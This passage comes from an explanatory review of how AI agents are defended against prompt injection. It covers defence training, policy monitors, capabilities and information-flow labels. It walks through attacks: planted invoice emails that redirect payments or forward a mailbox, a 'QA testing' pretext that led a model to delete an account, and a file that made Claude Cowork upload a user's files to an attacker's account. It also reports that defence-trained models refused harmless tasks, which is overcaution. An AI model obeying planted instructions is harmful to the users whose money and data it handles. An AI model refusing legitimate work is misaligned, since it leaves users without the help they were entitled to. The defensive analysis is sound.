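| Llama 3.1 with Meta's own SecAlign | 5% | 86% |
| Mistral, original | 2% | 51% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 76% | 14% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 46% | 1% |

A failure at the first step was often recoverable. The Llama 3 model with StruQ failed at that step on 77% of tasks but still finished 80% of all tasks, only slightly fewer than the original model. The Mistral models' completion rates, however, collapsed.

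The study shows that defence training can ruin an agent, but not that it usually does. Meta's own version of SecAlign was hardly damaged, which suggests that the damage came from how the researchers trained the other models. In their example of SecAlign training data, the preferred answer declines to follow the planted instruction but leaves the user's task undone, whereas the original method prefers an answer that does the task. Rewarding refusals could well produce a model that refuses harmless work. All of these models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and developers of leading models train on far more varied material.

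In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao also claim that safety training can make a model less safe. In one attack, a message asks the agent to delete a user's account as part of "QA testing". The original Llama 3 model refused, but the StruQ version deleted the account. Attacks with this kind of cover story got past the StruQ version 78% of the time and the original 22% of the time. But the researchers picked 160 of their 289 attack prompts because an original model had refused them and a defended model had complied, and the other 129 because those had got past several defences. Prompts chosen this way prove that such failures exist, but they can't show whether the training made the models less safe overall.

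The figure of "under 15% of requests" for least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, is based on *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *FORTIS* tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without any extra defence training. In one test, a model had to choose the narrowest suitable "skill", a written guide to one kind of task, from a list of 20. In the other, it received the right skill and had to choose tools. Opus 4.7 did best overall, giving exactly the right answer in 54.8% of cases on the first test and 26.1% on the second. The figure comes from multiplying these two rates, which gives 14.3%.

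The figure is an estimate, because no model went through both stages on the same request. It also counts answers that were too narrow as failures. The researchers' own "fail" category covers only going too far or giving no usable answer. By that measure, Opus 4.7 failed 35.5% and 47.4% of the time in the two stages, and the same multiplication gives about 34% of requests without a failure. This may still be too harsh, because the second test treats any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even a harmless one. Even so, a third is a poor result for a control meant to keep an agent within its permissions.

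### Writing the permission down

Developers can state in the prompt what the user has authorised the model to do. For example, an invoice assistant's system prompt could allow it to pay only florists the user has paid before, up to £500. If the model doesn't see what the user allowed, it is usually because someone designed the system that way.

Li and Zhao's main evidence against this kind of remedy is the separate role for untrusted text in Meta's SecAlign model. They object that a developer would have to identify hostile text before labeling it. In an agent, however, the harness can identify text by its source and label everything from a tool as untrusted, whether or not it is hostile. *The Autonomy Tax* reports that the model finished 89.7% of its tasks when tool text was labeled this way.

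The FORTIS results are better evidence. In the tool test, every model had the full skill document in its context, including what the skill did and did not permit. Failure rates still ranged from 45% to 67%, and from 71% to 96% when a request came close to the skill's limits. The models often chose a broader tool when it needed fewer details to run. The researchers didn't show the models how much privilege each tool carried, because they wanted to see what models would do with ordinary documentation. A direct instruction to use the narrowest tool or training on the task might have helped.

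Writing the permission into the prompt supplies the missing information, but the model must still follow it. Following it is another learned tendency with its own miss rate, and an attacker can try to override it with a planted email in the same prompt. The fourth premise therefore adds less to the argument than Li and Zhao suggest. Once the permission is in the prompt, the case against relying on the model to follow it is the same as the case against relying on the model to ignore planted instructions.

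An outside check also needs the information. Li and Zhao propose comparing each action with the user's grant before it takes effect, but they list specifying that grant for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. The advantage of an outside check is that once someone has specified the grant, an email cannot cause the check to make an exception.

### The comparison with human staff

Companies employ accounts clerks even though criminals sometimes trick them with false invoices. If it is acceptable for people to miss some attacks, it may seem unfair to demand that a model miss none.

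Companies set spending limits and ask for a second signature on large payments rather than relying on a clerk's good character alone. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that societies tighten such limits as the possible damage grows, from punishment after a theft, to licences for drivers, to physical barriers and several people's approval for nuclear weapons. On this view, a model can be trustworthy enough for a job and still need limits.

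The comparison also overstates the security of models in one respect. A trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next, but copies of an assistant share the same weights, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on many others.

### What survives of the argument

The argument that a trained tendency cannot be a security boundary does not rule out achieving safety through training. Nobody has proved that a trained model must have a miss rate large enough to matter, and models can learn restraint if developers give them the relevant information. The evidence is also too weak to support Li and Zhao's suggestion that developers could remove model-level defences.

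When an attacker can write part of what an agent reads, no developer can currently guarantee through training alone that the agent will never take a forbidden action, because nobody can put a reliable upper limit on how often the agent will fail against an attacker who is searching for failures. A trained tendency therefore reduces risk but is not a security boundary.

How much this matters depends on the possible loss. If an assistant can spend up to £20 a week on flowers, a low miss rate may be all the protection its user needs. If an assistant has access to a company's bank account, a control outside the model should make it impossible for the assistant to empty the account.

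Even then, the outside guarantee covers only actions that someone has forbidden. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish preventing unauthorised actions from preventing all harm, because a user with permission to send mail can still send something harmful. A rule against mail to unknown addresses would be enough in case B, but in case C a rule that permits the florist's payment could also permit the thief's version.

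## Checking each action and limiting the agent's authority

An outside control can rule out an action only if every attempt at that action passes through it. Computer security researchers worked out the requirements for such a control in the early 1970s. The threat they considered was much like a hijacked agent. It was a user with a legitimate account on a shared computer who could run any program and might be hostile.

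### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examines this threat for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share machines. It proposes a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor compares each attempt with a record of what that program may do. The record is like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted uses in the cells.

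The monitor has to meet three conditions:

1. Every access goes through it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
2. Nobody can tamper with it. A program that could change the monitor could give itself any permission.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they cannot know that it works in every case.

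Commercial systems of the time did not meet these conditions. The hardware of one Honeywell computer kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it stopped checking whenever the operating system ran on that program's behalf. The operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Anderson also put little trust in teams hired to break into systems, since a failed break-in doesn't show that a system is secure. The remaining option is to analyze the code, and the study already suggests proving programs correct.

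An agent's monitor belongs in the harness, where it can check each tool call the model writes before the action runs. The model can't do this job itself, because nobody can completely analyse billions of weights. Covering every action is difficult, because even if the harness checks each call to the mail tool, an agent that can also run code with network access can send data without that tool.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires checking every access to every object, including during startup and recovery from a fault. Claude Code once failed to meet this requirement, and Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings as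 it started, so a command that an attacker had planted there ran before the user could say whether to trust the folder.

Another principle is to refuse any action that no rule allows. A missing permission then blocks a legitimate action, and a user soon complains. If the system instead allowed everything that no rule prohibited, a missing prohibition would let a harmful action through, perhaps without anyone noticing. Least privilege, which the FORTIS tests measured in models, comes from the same list. Saltzer and Schroeder value it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even when there is no attacker.

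### A rule for the payment tool

The monitor needs a policy to check against. Xiang and colleagues describe a policy as a predicate, a function whose answer is yes or no. Its inputs are the step the agent proposes, $e_t$, and the history of the run so far, $h_t$:

$$\pi(e_t, h_t) \in \{0, 1\}$$

The harness carries out the step only if the answer is 1. A policy for the invoice assistant's payment tool could be this short:

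```
allow make_payment(account, amount) when
    account is in confirmed_payees
    and amount <= 500
    and amount + paid_today <= 1000
otherwise block
```

The checks on the account and payment size use only the proposed call, while the check on the daily total also uses the history. If the assistant tries to pay three invoices of £400, the first two go through and the third fails because it would bring the total to £1,200. Without the daily limit, an attacker could empty the account in payments of £500.

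The rule applies regardless of why the model requested a payment. Even if an attacker controls every word the model writes, the most they can do with this tool is send £1,000 a day to accounts the user has confirmed. This limit holds only if the agent has no other way to move money and cannot add accounts to the list of confirmed payees, because an attacker who could edit the list could pay themselves without breaking the rule.

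A rule also has to check the details of each function call. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking had permission to call the function it used. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) points out that a monitor that checks only this permission would have allowed the cancellation. The monitor also has to check whose booking it is. Similarly, a rule that says only that the invoice assistant "may use the payment tool" would permit a payment of any size to anyone.

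### Letting a model write the rules

One fixed policy can't fit every task. An agent asked to "email Alice an update" has to send mail, but sending mail would be suspicious if the user had asked it to "summarise my unread mail". In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy for each request, and ordinary code enforces it.

Progent's rules allow or forbid calls to a named tool depending on the details of the call. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. When the system blocks a call, it tells the agent why so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

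The policy writer first sees only the user's request and the list of tools. For "pay the florist's invoice that came this morning", it might allow only a search of this morning's mail. Once the agent has found the invoice, the policy has to change to allow a payment. This is risky because the model that proposes the change may now have read the florist's mail, including anything an attacker planted there.

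Progent therefore compares the old policy with the new one. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

and otherwise it is an expansion. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, looks for any call that $P'$ allows and $P$ does not. Lowering a payment limit from £500 to £200 is a narrowing, and Progent applies it at once. Adding permission to forward mail is an expansion, which needs approval. Between approvals the set of allowed calls can only shrink, whatever the policy writer has read.

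Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, acted as the agent and also wrote the policies.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Policy written once from the request, then fixed | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
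| A person reviews the policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by hand brought the rate to zero. The agents completed about as many harmless tasks as before.

The 1.0% figure comes from the setting that approved every expansion of permissions, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The guarantee about shrinking permissions therefore had no effect in that test. The improvement came from a model that wrote sensible policies and code that enforced them, so part of the protection still depended on the model's learned judgement. Xiang and colleagues object to this reliance on a model, because outside text reaches the model that updates the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical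 Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern, that text planted in a tool result could loosen the rules. Three kinds of attack aimed at the update step raised the success rate only slightly, but an attacker could try many others.

The objection is much weaker if someone has to approve expansions, because planted text can then at most cause the system to ask a question. Only 6% of updates needed approval, but the figure could be much higher in real work, since Xiang and colleagues count just 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require a change of plan or policy along the way. The 0% result also depends on the assumption that the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. Real users are less careful. Anthropic found that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up.

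Benchmarks like AgentDojo combine how often an attack fools the agent's model with whether the check then stops the action. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tested only the check, by bypassing the model and sending harmful tool calls straight to the component that validates them. This is a better way to test a monitor, because the result doesn't depend on how well the model was trained. The validator applies fixed rules and passes harder cases to a classifier, then to a language model. It blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks and no harmless actions. The strictest configuration blocked all 280 attacks.

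### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfectly built monitor of this kind cannot enforce some policies. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms, including reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only rules whose violation can be detected at a definite step.

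The argument follows from what such a monitor has to work with. It observes one run, so the rule must be a condition that each run meets or breaks on its own, regardless of what happens in other runs. It has no knowledge of the future. If the steps so far break the rule, it has to stop the run even though a later step might have put things right, because the run could end before that step. And it has to decide after finitely many steps. If $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ means that run $\sigma$ obeys the rule, and $\sigma[..i]$ is its first $i$ steps, these requirements give

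$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i]\,\tau)$$

In words, every run that breaks the rule reaches a step after which no continuation $\tau$ can make the run comply. Computer scientists call rules of this form safety properties, a much narrower sense of "safety" than the one in AI safety.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor refuses every message. A monitor can also enforce the payment rule above, since a payment that is too large breaks the rule as soon as the agent proposes it.

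"The florist eventually gets paid" does not qualify, because however long the assistant delays, it could still pay at the next step, so the rule is never definitely broken. Schneider gives a similar example from online shopping. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. Monitors that can delay actions or insert their own can do somewhat more, for example by holding back a payment until the flowers arrive.

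Rules about information flow also fall outside the class. An outgoing mail gives away a secret if the mail would have been different had the secret been different, and a monitor can't tell this from a single run. The requirement that the mail not depend on the secret is called noninterference. A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file, but this also blocks harmless messages. Under that ban, the invoice assistant could not read the florist's mail and then send a receipt.

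Even when a rule qualifies, someone has to define the forbidden step correctly. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and a ban on sending works only if the definition of "send" covers them all. The monitor also needs the relevant facts. In case C, the payment to an account the florist does not own happens at a definite step, so the theorem doesn't rule out stopping it. A monitor could stop it if it had a reliable record of who owns each account.

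### The confused deputy

A monitor that checks every request against the requester's permissions can still allow an obvious abuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
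2. The company wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so the compiler also recorded them in a file in SYSX.
3. To make that possible, the operators gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.
4. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and opened it. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

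The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. As the user's deputy, the compiler used its own authority to write to a file the user had chosen.

Checking which program made the request doesn't prevent this, because the operating system did check, and the compiler had permission. If the system had checked the user's permissions instead, the compiler couldn't have written its statistics. Hardy also considers having the compiler check the file name. It couldn't reject every file in SYSX, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Rejecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file was added.

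Tymshare then let a program declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. The conditions for opening a file grew to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy traces the problem to the separation between naming a file and having permission to use it. The user supplied the name, the operators had supplied the permission, and the operating system combined them without recording that they came from different people.

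### Capabilities

A capability combines the name of an object with permission to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The idea goes back to *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966). In that paper's design, each running program has a list of capabilities, and each capability names an object and the permitted ways to use it.

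With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a second capability, for a file the user could already write to. The compiler would use its own capability to record statistics and the user's to write debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct debugging output there. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describes how to do this on current systems. A separate program with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler doesn't have to look up a name that the user typed.

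Most systems instead use access control lists, which record who may use each resource. Both methods can represent Anderson's table. An access list holds one column, everyone who may use a given file, and a program's capabilities make up one row, everything that program may use. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two methods are fundamentally different, even though they look like two ways of storing the same information. In practice, a program under an access list names a resource and the system looks for any permission that fits, while a program with capabilities must present the specific permission it means to use.

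Capabilities also make it easier to see how much damage an agent could do, because a list of its capabilities shows what it can reach. An access list, by contrast, quickly shows who can reach a particular resource, such as the company's bank account.

A holder can make a weaker copy of a capability and pass that on. If the assistant gives part of its work to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts for the purpose, the capabilities for the invoice task could look like this:

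| Holder | Resource | Permitted use | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | This morning's mail | Search and read | After 10 minutes |
| Assistant | The user's bank account | One payment of up to £200 to the florist's confirmed account | After 10 minutes |
| Sub-agent that reads the invoice | The florist's message | Read | After 2 minutes |

The sub-agent's capability is a narrowed copy of the assistant's mail access that covers one message and lasts two minutes. If an instruction in that message takes over the sub-agent completely, the sub-agent still can't pay anyone or open other mail. But it can return a false answer to the assistant, so the assistant has to treat what it receives as untrusted.

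CoSAI recommends this kind of narrowing at every handover. A sub-agent should never have more authority than the agent that started it, whether in what it can use, what it can do or the conditions under which it can act. If another system can't express the narrower limit, the request should fail. For example, a bank that offers only full access to an account should not receive a request meant to be limited to one payment. Anthropic uses a simpler version in Claude Cowork. Each session's virtual machine gets its own token with reduced permissions, and the company can cancel that token without cancelling the user's.

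Ordinary code has to create and narrow these tokens, because a model that could write its own could give itself any permission. It is also safer to keep the tokens out of the model's context, since a planted instruction could cause the model to send any text there to an attacker. The harness can store each token and let the model refer to it by a label such as "payment 1".

### Why an injected agent is a confused deputy

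An agent that obeys a planted instruction is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. In case B, the user has allowed the assistant to read and send mail. The attacker has no permissions and supplies only text naming the mailbox to forward and the address to send it to. When the harness checks who is making the request, it finds the user's assistant, which is allowed to send mail.

However, capabilities solve the compiler's problem better than the agent's. The compiler's programmer knew which line records statistics and which writes debugging output, and could assign each the right capability. In an agent, the model chooses which capability to use and for what purpose after reading the attacker's text. If the assistant holds one capability for reading the mailbox and another for sending mail to any address, a planted instruction can still cause it to use the two together.

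So for an agent, the benefit comes mostly from withholding capabilities. The assistant in the table can't forward the mailbox, even if someone persuades it to try, because it has no capability for sending mail. A user who asked it to pay the bill and then email a colleague would have to add that capability, which should at least be restricted to emailing that colleague.

### An approved address that granted too much

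It is easy to give an agent more authority than intended. Anthropic describes a case in Claude Cowork that outside researchers reported. Programs that the agent ran could reach the internet only through a proxy, which refused any address not on an approved list. The list included the address of Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work.

A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the files through because they went to an approved address, the same one the product needs for everything else.

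The sandbox worked as configured, but one entry on its list of permitted addresses allowed uploads to any customer's account, including an attacker's. The company had thought of the list as places the agent could safely contact. It now treats each entry as giving the agent every function that anyone can reach through that address. This is the problem Schneider describes with defining "send", since nobody had counted a connection to the company's own service as a way of sending files to an outsider.

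Anthropic fixed it by checking the account as well as the address. A new proxy inside the virtual machine passes a request to the company's service only if it carries the token issued for that session, so a request with someone else's key fails. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because the agent's requests look the same as any other customer's when they reach the company's servers.

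Similarly, adding the bank's address to the invoice assistant's approved list would let the assistant use everything the bank offers online, which might include adding payees and raising limits. A capability for one payment to one account grants much less authority, if the bank or the harness can enforce it.

### The three invoices under both controls

Suppose the harness uses the payment rule from earlier and gives the assistant only the capabilities in the table. The results depend on whether the user has paid this florist before.

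| Case | Florist already confirmed | First invoice from this florist |
|---|---|---|
| A: genuine invoice | The payment goes through | The harness blocks the payment until the user confirms the account |
| B: instruction to forward the mailbox | The mailbox stays put, and the payment goes through | The mailbox stays put, and the payment waits for the user |
| C: thief's account number | The harness blocks the payment, because the number differs from the confirmed one | The payment waits for the user, who may confirm the thief's account |

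Case B is where these controls do best, because it makes no difference whether the assistant obeys the instruction.

In Case C, the list of confirmed accounts works better than a rule that checked only the amount. The list shows which account belongs to the florist, so the theft fails even if the model notices nothing odd. A new florist wouldn't be on the list, so the account number would have to be confirmed another way. If the harness copied the number from the email into the assistant's capability, it would give the assistant permission to pay the thief. Asking the user is better, but the number will match if the user checks it against the same email.

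An attacker can also trick the agent into an action the rules permit. Suppose the user has two confirmed florists and asks the assistant to order from whichever is cheaper. One florist sends an email falsely claiming that the other has doubled its prices, so the assistant orders from the sender. The order is within the spending limit and goes to a confirmed payee, so it passes every check even though the reason for it is false. Shi and colleagues removed two similar attacks from their tests. In both, planted text steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that someone who controls the information could mislead a person just as easily. That is a fair reason to leave the attacks out, but it means Progent's low attack success rates don't cover them.

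Rules on tool calls also do not cover the assistant's ordinary replies. A planted instruction could make the assistant tell the user that the florist's bill has gone to a debt collector and that they should phone a certain number. The user might do so, and the rules would not block the message because it involves no tool.

A policy that checks only the tool and the recipient can also miss private data in a permitted message. If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice and send the florist a confirmation, the policy has to allow mail to the florist. An attacker who has broken into the florist's mailbox could plant an instruction to paste the user's other messages into that confirmation. The policy would allow the email because the tool and the recipient are both correct, and the policy doesn't track where the text came from.

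## Tracking where data comes from and where it may go

The harness can stop the assistant from pasting private messages into the florist's confirmation only if it tracks where the pasted text came from. In information-flow control, the harness labels each piece of data, updates the labels as the agent copies and combines data, and checks them before the agent acts.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave the method its mathematical form. Most access controls of the time restricted which files a program could open, but not where the contents could go afterwards. A program allowed to read a secret file and write to a public one could copy the secret contents into the public file without breaking any rule.

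### Labels and how they combine

A secrecy label records who may read a piece of data. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret. A trust label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and its simplest values are trusted and untrusted. Security researchers call these two properties confidentiality and integrity. If $\sqsubseteq$ means "may flow to", the basic rules are

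$$\text{public} \sqsubseteq \text{secret} \qquad \text{trusted} \sqsubseteq \text{untrusted}$$

and neither flow may go the other way. The second rule can look upside down. It is harmless for the user's own words to end up in a document that also quotes strangers, but a stranger's words should not end up somewhere that has to be trusted, such as the destination of a payment.

When a program computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the result gets the lowest label that both inputs may flow to, called the join:

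$$\ell(z) = \ell(x) \sqcup \ell(y)$$

Anything derived from public and secret data is secret, and anything derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Denning argues that any consistent system needs rules like these. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C, because a program could otherwise send it through B. The result of a calculation must be at least as restricted as each input, or a program could add zero to a secret number and publish the answer. Labels that combine in this way form what mathematicians call a lattice.

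A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists for agents. When an agent combines two texts, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if the user and the florist may read one email, and the user and a doctor may read another, only the user may read a text that draws on both.

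Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules:

- **Trusted action:** an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if it depends on trusted data alone.
- **Permitted flow:** a message may go out only if every recipient may read all the data in it.

The permitted-flow rule would block the confirmation to the florist if it contained text from the doctor's email, because the florist is not on that email's list of readers.

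### Explicit and implicit flows

Copying a secret into a message is an explicit flow. Denning points out that a program can also give a secret away through a choice. Suppose $b$ starts at 1 and the program runs this line:

```
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

Anyone who sees $b$ afterwards knows whether $a$ was 0, although the program never copied $a$. Even when $a$ is not 0 and the program skips the assignment, the unchanged $b$ shows that $a$ was not 0. This is an implicit flow. An agent could cause one if its user said "cancel Saturday's flowers if my test results are bad". The cancellation would contain no medical text, but a florist who knew about the instruction would learn that the results were bad.

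Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a requirement that covers both kinds of flow. Let $w$ be any sequence of commands from a system's users, and $V_u(w)$ what user $u$ sees after it. Let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from a group $G$ removed. The group does not interfere with $u$ if, for every $w$,

$$V_u(w) = V_u(p_G(w))$$

$u$ sees exactly what they would have seen if the group $G$ had done nothing. This property is called noninterference, and Schneider showed that a monitor cannot enforce it exactly by watching a single run. It can express secrecy, if $G$ is the doctor and $u$ is the florist, or trust, if $G$ is everyone who sends the user mail and $u$ is the bank.

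But an assistant that met the trust version could never respond to a florist's invoice by paying it, since the bank would have to see the same payments with or without the invoice. The secrecy version can also be too strict. The Purdue University lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* give the example of a secret message encrypted with a random key. What an eavesdropper sees depends on the message, so noninterference fails, even though the eavesdropper learns nothing about the message. Practical systems therefore provide weaker guarantees.

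### Why labels spread in an agent

Software can follow data through an ordinary program line by line. Denning describes a machine that handles implicit flows by raising a program's label when the program enters a branch that depends on a secret, and lowering it when the branch ends.

Data can't be tracked through a language model by following lines and branches of code. As Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) note in *GIF*, any token in the model's context may affect any token it writes, so the cautious label for its output is the join of the labels on everything in the context. Once the invoice assistant reads the florist's email, everything it writes is labelled untrusted, even in later steps, because the email stays in the prompt. Researchers call this gradual spread of restrictions label creep.

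Costa and colleagues tested label checks on AgentDojo, the benchmark from the Progent tests, using GPT-4o. Adding the checks to an ordinary agent cut its completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on messaging tasks, even with no attacks. The rate for travel tasks hardly fell, because many travel tools could still run after the agent had read untrusted text.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated groups of agents, varying the number of agents, their connections and their tools. These design choices strongly affected how far labels spread, but they could not fully prevent the loss of usefulness.

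Developers can't rely on a model to judge for itself which parts of its context to trust. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models, including those in several widely used agents, could mistake an attacker's text for trusted data, such as the name of a message's author. Leading agent defences kept the success rate of planted instructions below 1%, but attacks that imitated trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

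A model cannot reliably tell trusted data from untrusted data by its appearance, so the harness has to label data by its source as it arrives and keep the labels where incoming text, such as an email, cannot change them. Xiang and colleagues criticise a system called AgentArmor for a related weakness. AgentArmor uses a model to work out which data influenced which action, and that model reads the attacker's text.

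Developers also have to decide how finely to label data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label each passage by the site it came from, but notes that a model's context mixes text from many sources.

Štorek and colleagues try to limit the spread by measuring how much each passage affects the output. Their method estimates how far the model's predictions would shift if the numbers representing a passage changed slightly. In one example, a job applicant's CV contained a planted instruction to recommend the applicant. Its estimated influence on the recommendation was 82 bits, compared with 27 bits for the employer's criteria.

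The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, their measure does not underestimate the influence of small changes. But attackers can make large changes, and someone still has to decide how much influence is too much, so the method is better suited to finding suspicious actions than to guaranteeing that none are missed.

### Hiding text from the model

A more dependable remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the context altogether. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, does this with variables. Its planner is the part of the agent that chooses the next step. If a tool returns data that would raise the label of the planner's context, FIDES stores the data and shows the planner only a name for it. The invoice assistant would work like this:

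1. The planner searches the morning's mail. It sees that there is a message, but a name such as `mail_1.body` replaces the text.
2. It asks a separate model, which has no tools, to find the account number and the amount in `mail_1.body`. FIDES stores the answers as `account_1` and `amount_1`, both labelled untrusted.
3. The planner writes the call `make_payment(account_1, amount_1)`, and the harness fills in the values.

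The planner never reads the florist's words, so its decision to pay is based on the user's request and stays trusted, but the values are still untrusted.

Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the hidden text before it can choose the next step. For example, the user might ask it to update the calendar if the florist's email proposes a new delivery date. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. The label records this restriction, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but can't put a new instruction in it.

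*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) warns, however, that a planner could eventually extract everything in a hidden variable by asking about it repeatedly, even if each answer is short. Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify an eight-digit account number. The researchers therefore limit how many calls the planner can make.

If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) confines this effect to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can use tools normally until it reads untrusted data, after which the label rules restrict it. The main agent stays trusted as long as it does not read the sub-agent's answer.

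### Declassification and endorsement

Users sometimes want to do what the rules prohibit, so a useful system needs a way to change labels. Declassification lowers a secrecy label, for example so that a doctor's letter can go to an insurer. Endorsement raises a trust label, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, such as using a particular account number for a particular payment.

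An attacker who can trigger either of these can get around the rules. One safeguard is to release private data only when the decision to send it came from a trusted context. The assistant could then send a private file to a new contact if the user asked it to, but not if the instruction came from an email.

A person can also approve each blocked action separately. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare this method with endorsement, using an email that lists ten tasks. With separate approval, the user has to answer ten questions. If the user endorses the email, the agent can read it without losing its trusted label and then do all ten tasks. But endorsement covers everything in the email, so if an attacker has added an eleventh task, the agent may carry that out too. A separate question would at least have shown that task to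 the user.

Kolluri and colleagues include endorsement in their system but not declassification. They argue that whether private data should be sent depends heavily on the situation, so a person should decide for each message.

### How well FIDES works

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo against attackers who knew which tools the agent had. The task columns show how many of the user's tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

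| Agent, using GPT-4o | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The label checks reduced successful attacks to zero for both agents. The hidden variables mainly recovered some of the usefulness lost to the checks. Averaged over the four task groups, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. The paper's introduction says the hiding mechanism alone lowers task completion by only 6.3%, but the GPT-4o results show a drop of almost 24 percentage points.

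With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES led the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points. Some failures had nothing to do with the model's ability. For example, many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent if the file is untrusted.

The zeros in the table depend partly on how the researchers set up and scored the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but nobody would know which fields future attacks will use. AgentDojo also counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but the researchers inspected and discounted them. They discounted an attack if the checks had blocked it, if the policy allowed the resulting action, or if it altered a text without changing the agent's steps. The last criterion would cover an email that made the assistant give its user a false summary.

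The policies in these tests did not check whether the details of a tool call were trusted. In the invoice example, this means they checked the decision to make a payment, but not the source of the account number.

Microsoft announced in May 2026 that developers could use FIDES in its Agent Framework, where content carries both a trust label and a secrecy label (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*).

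### Planning around the labels

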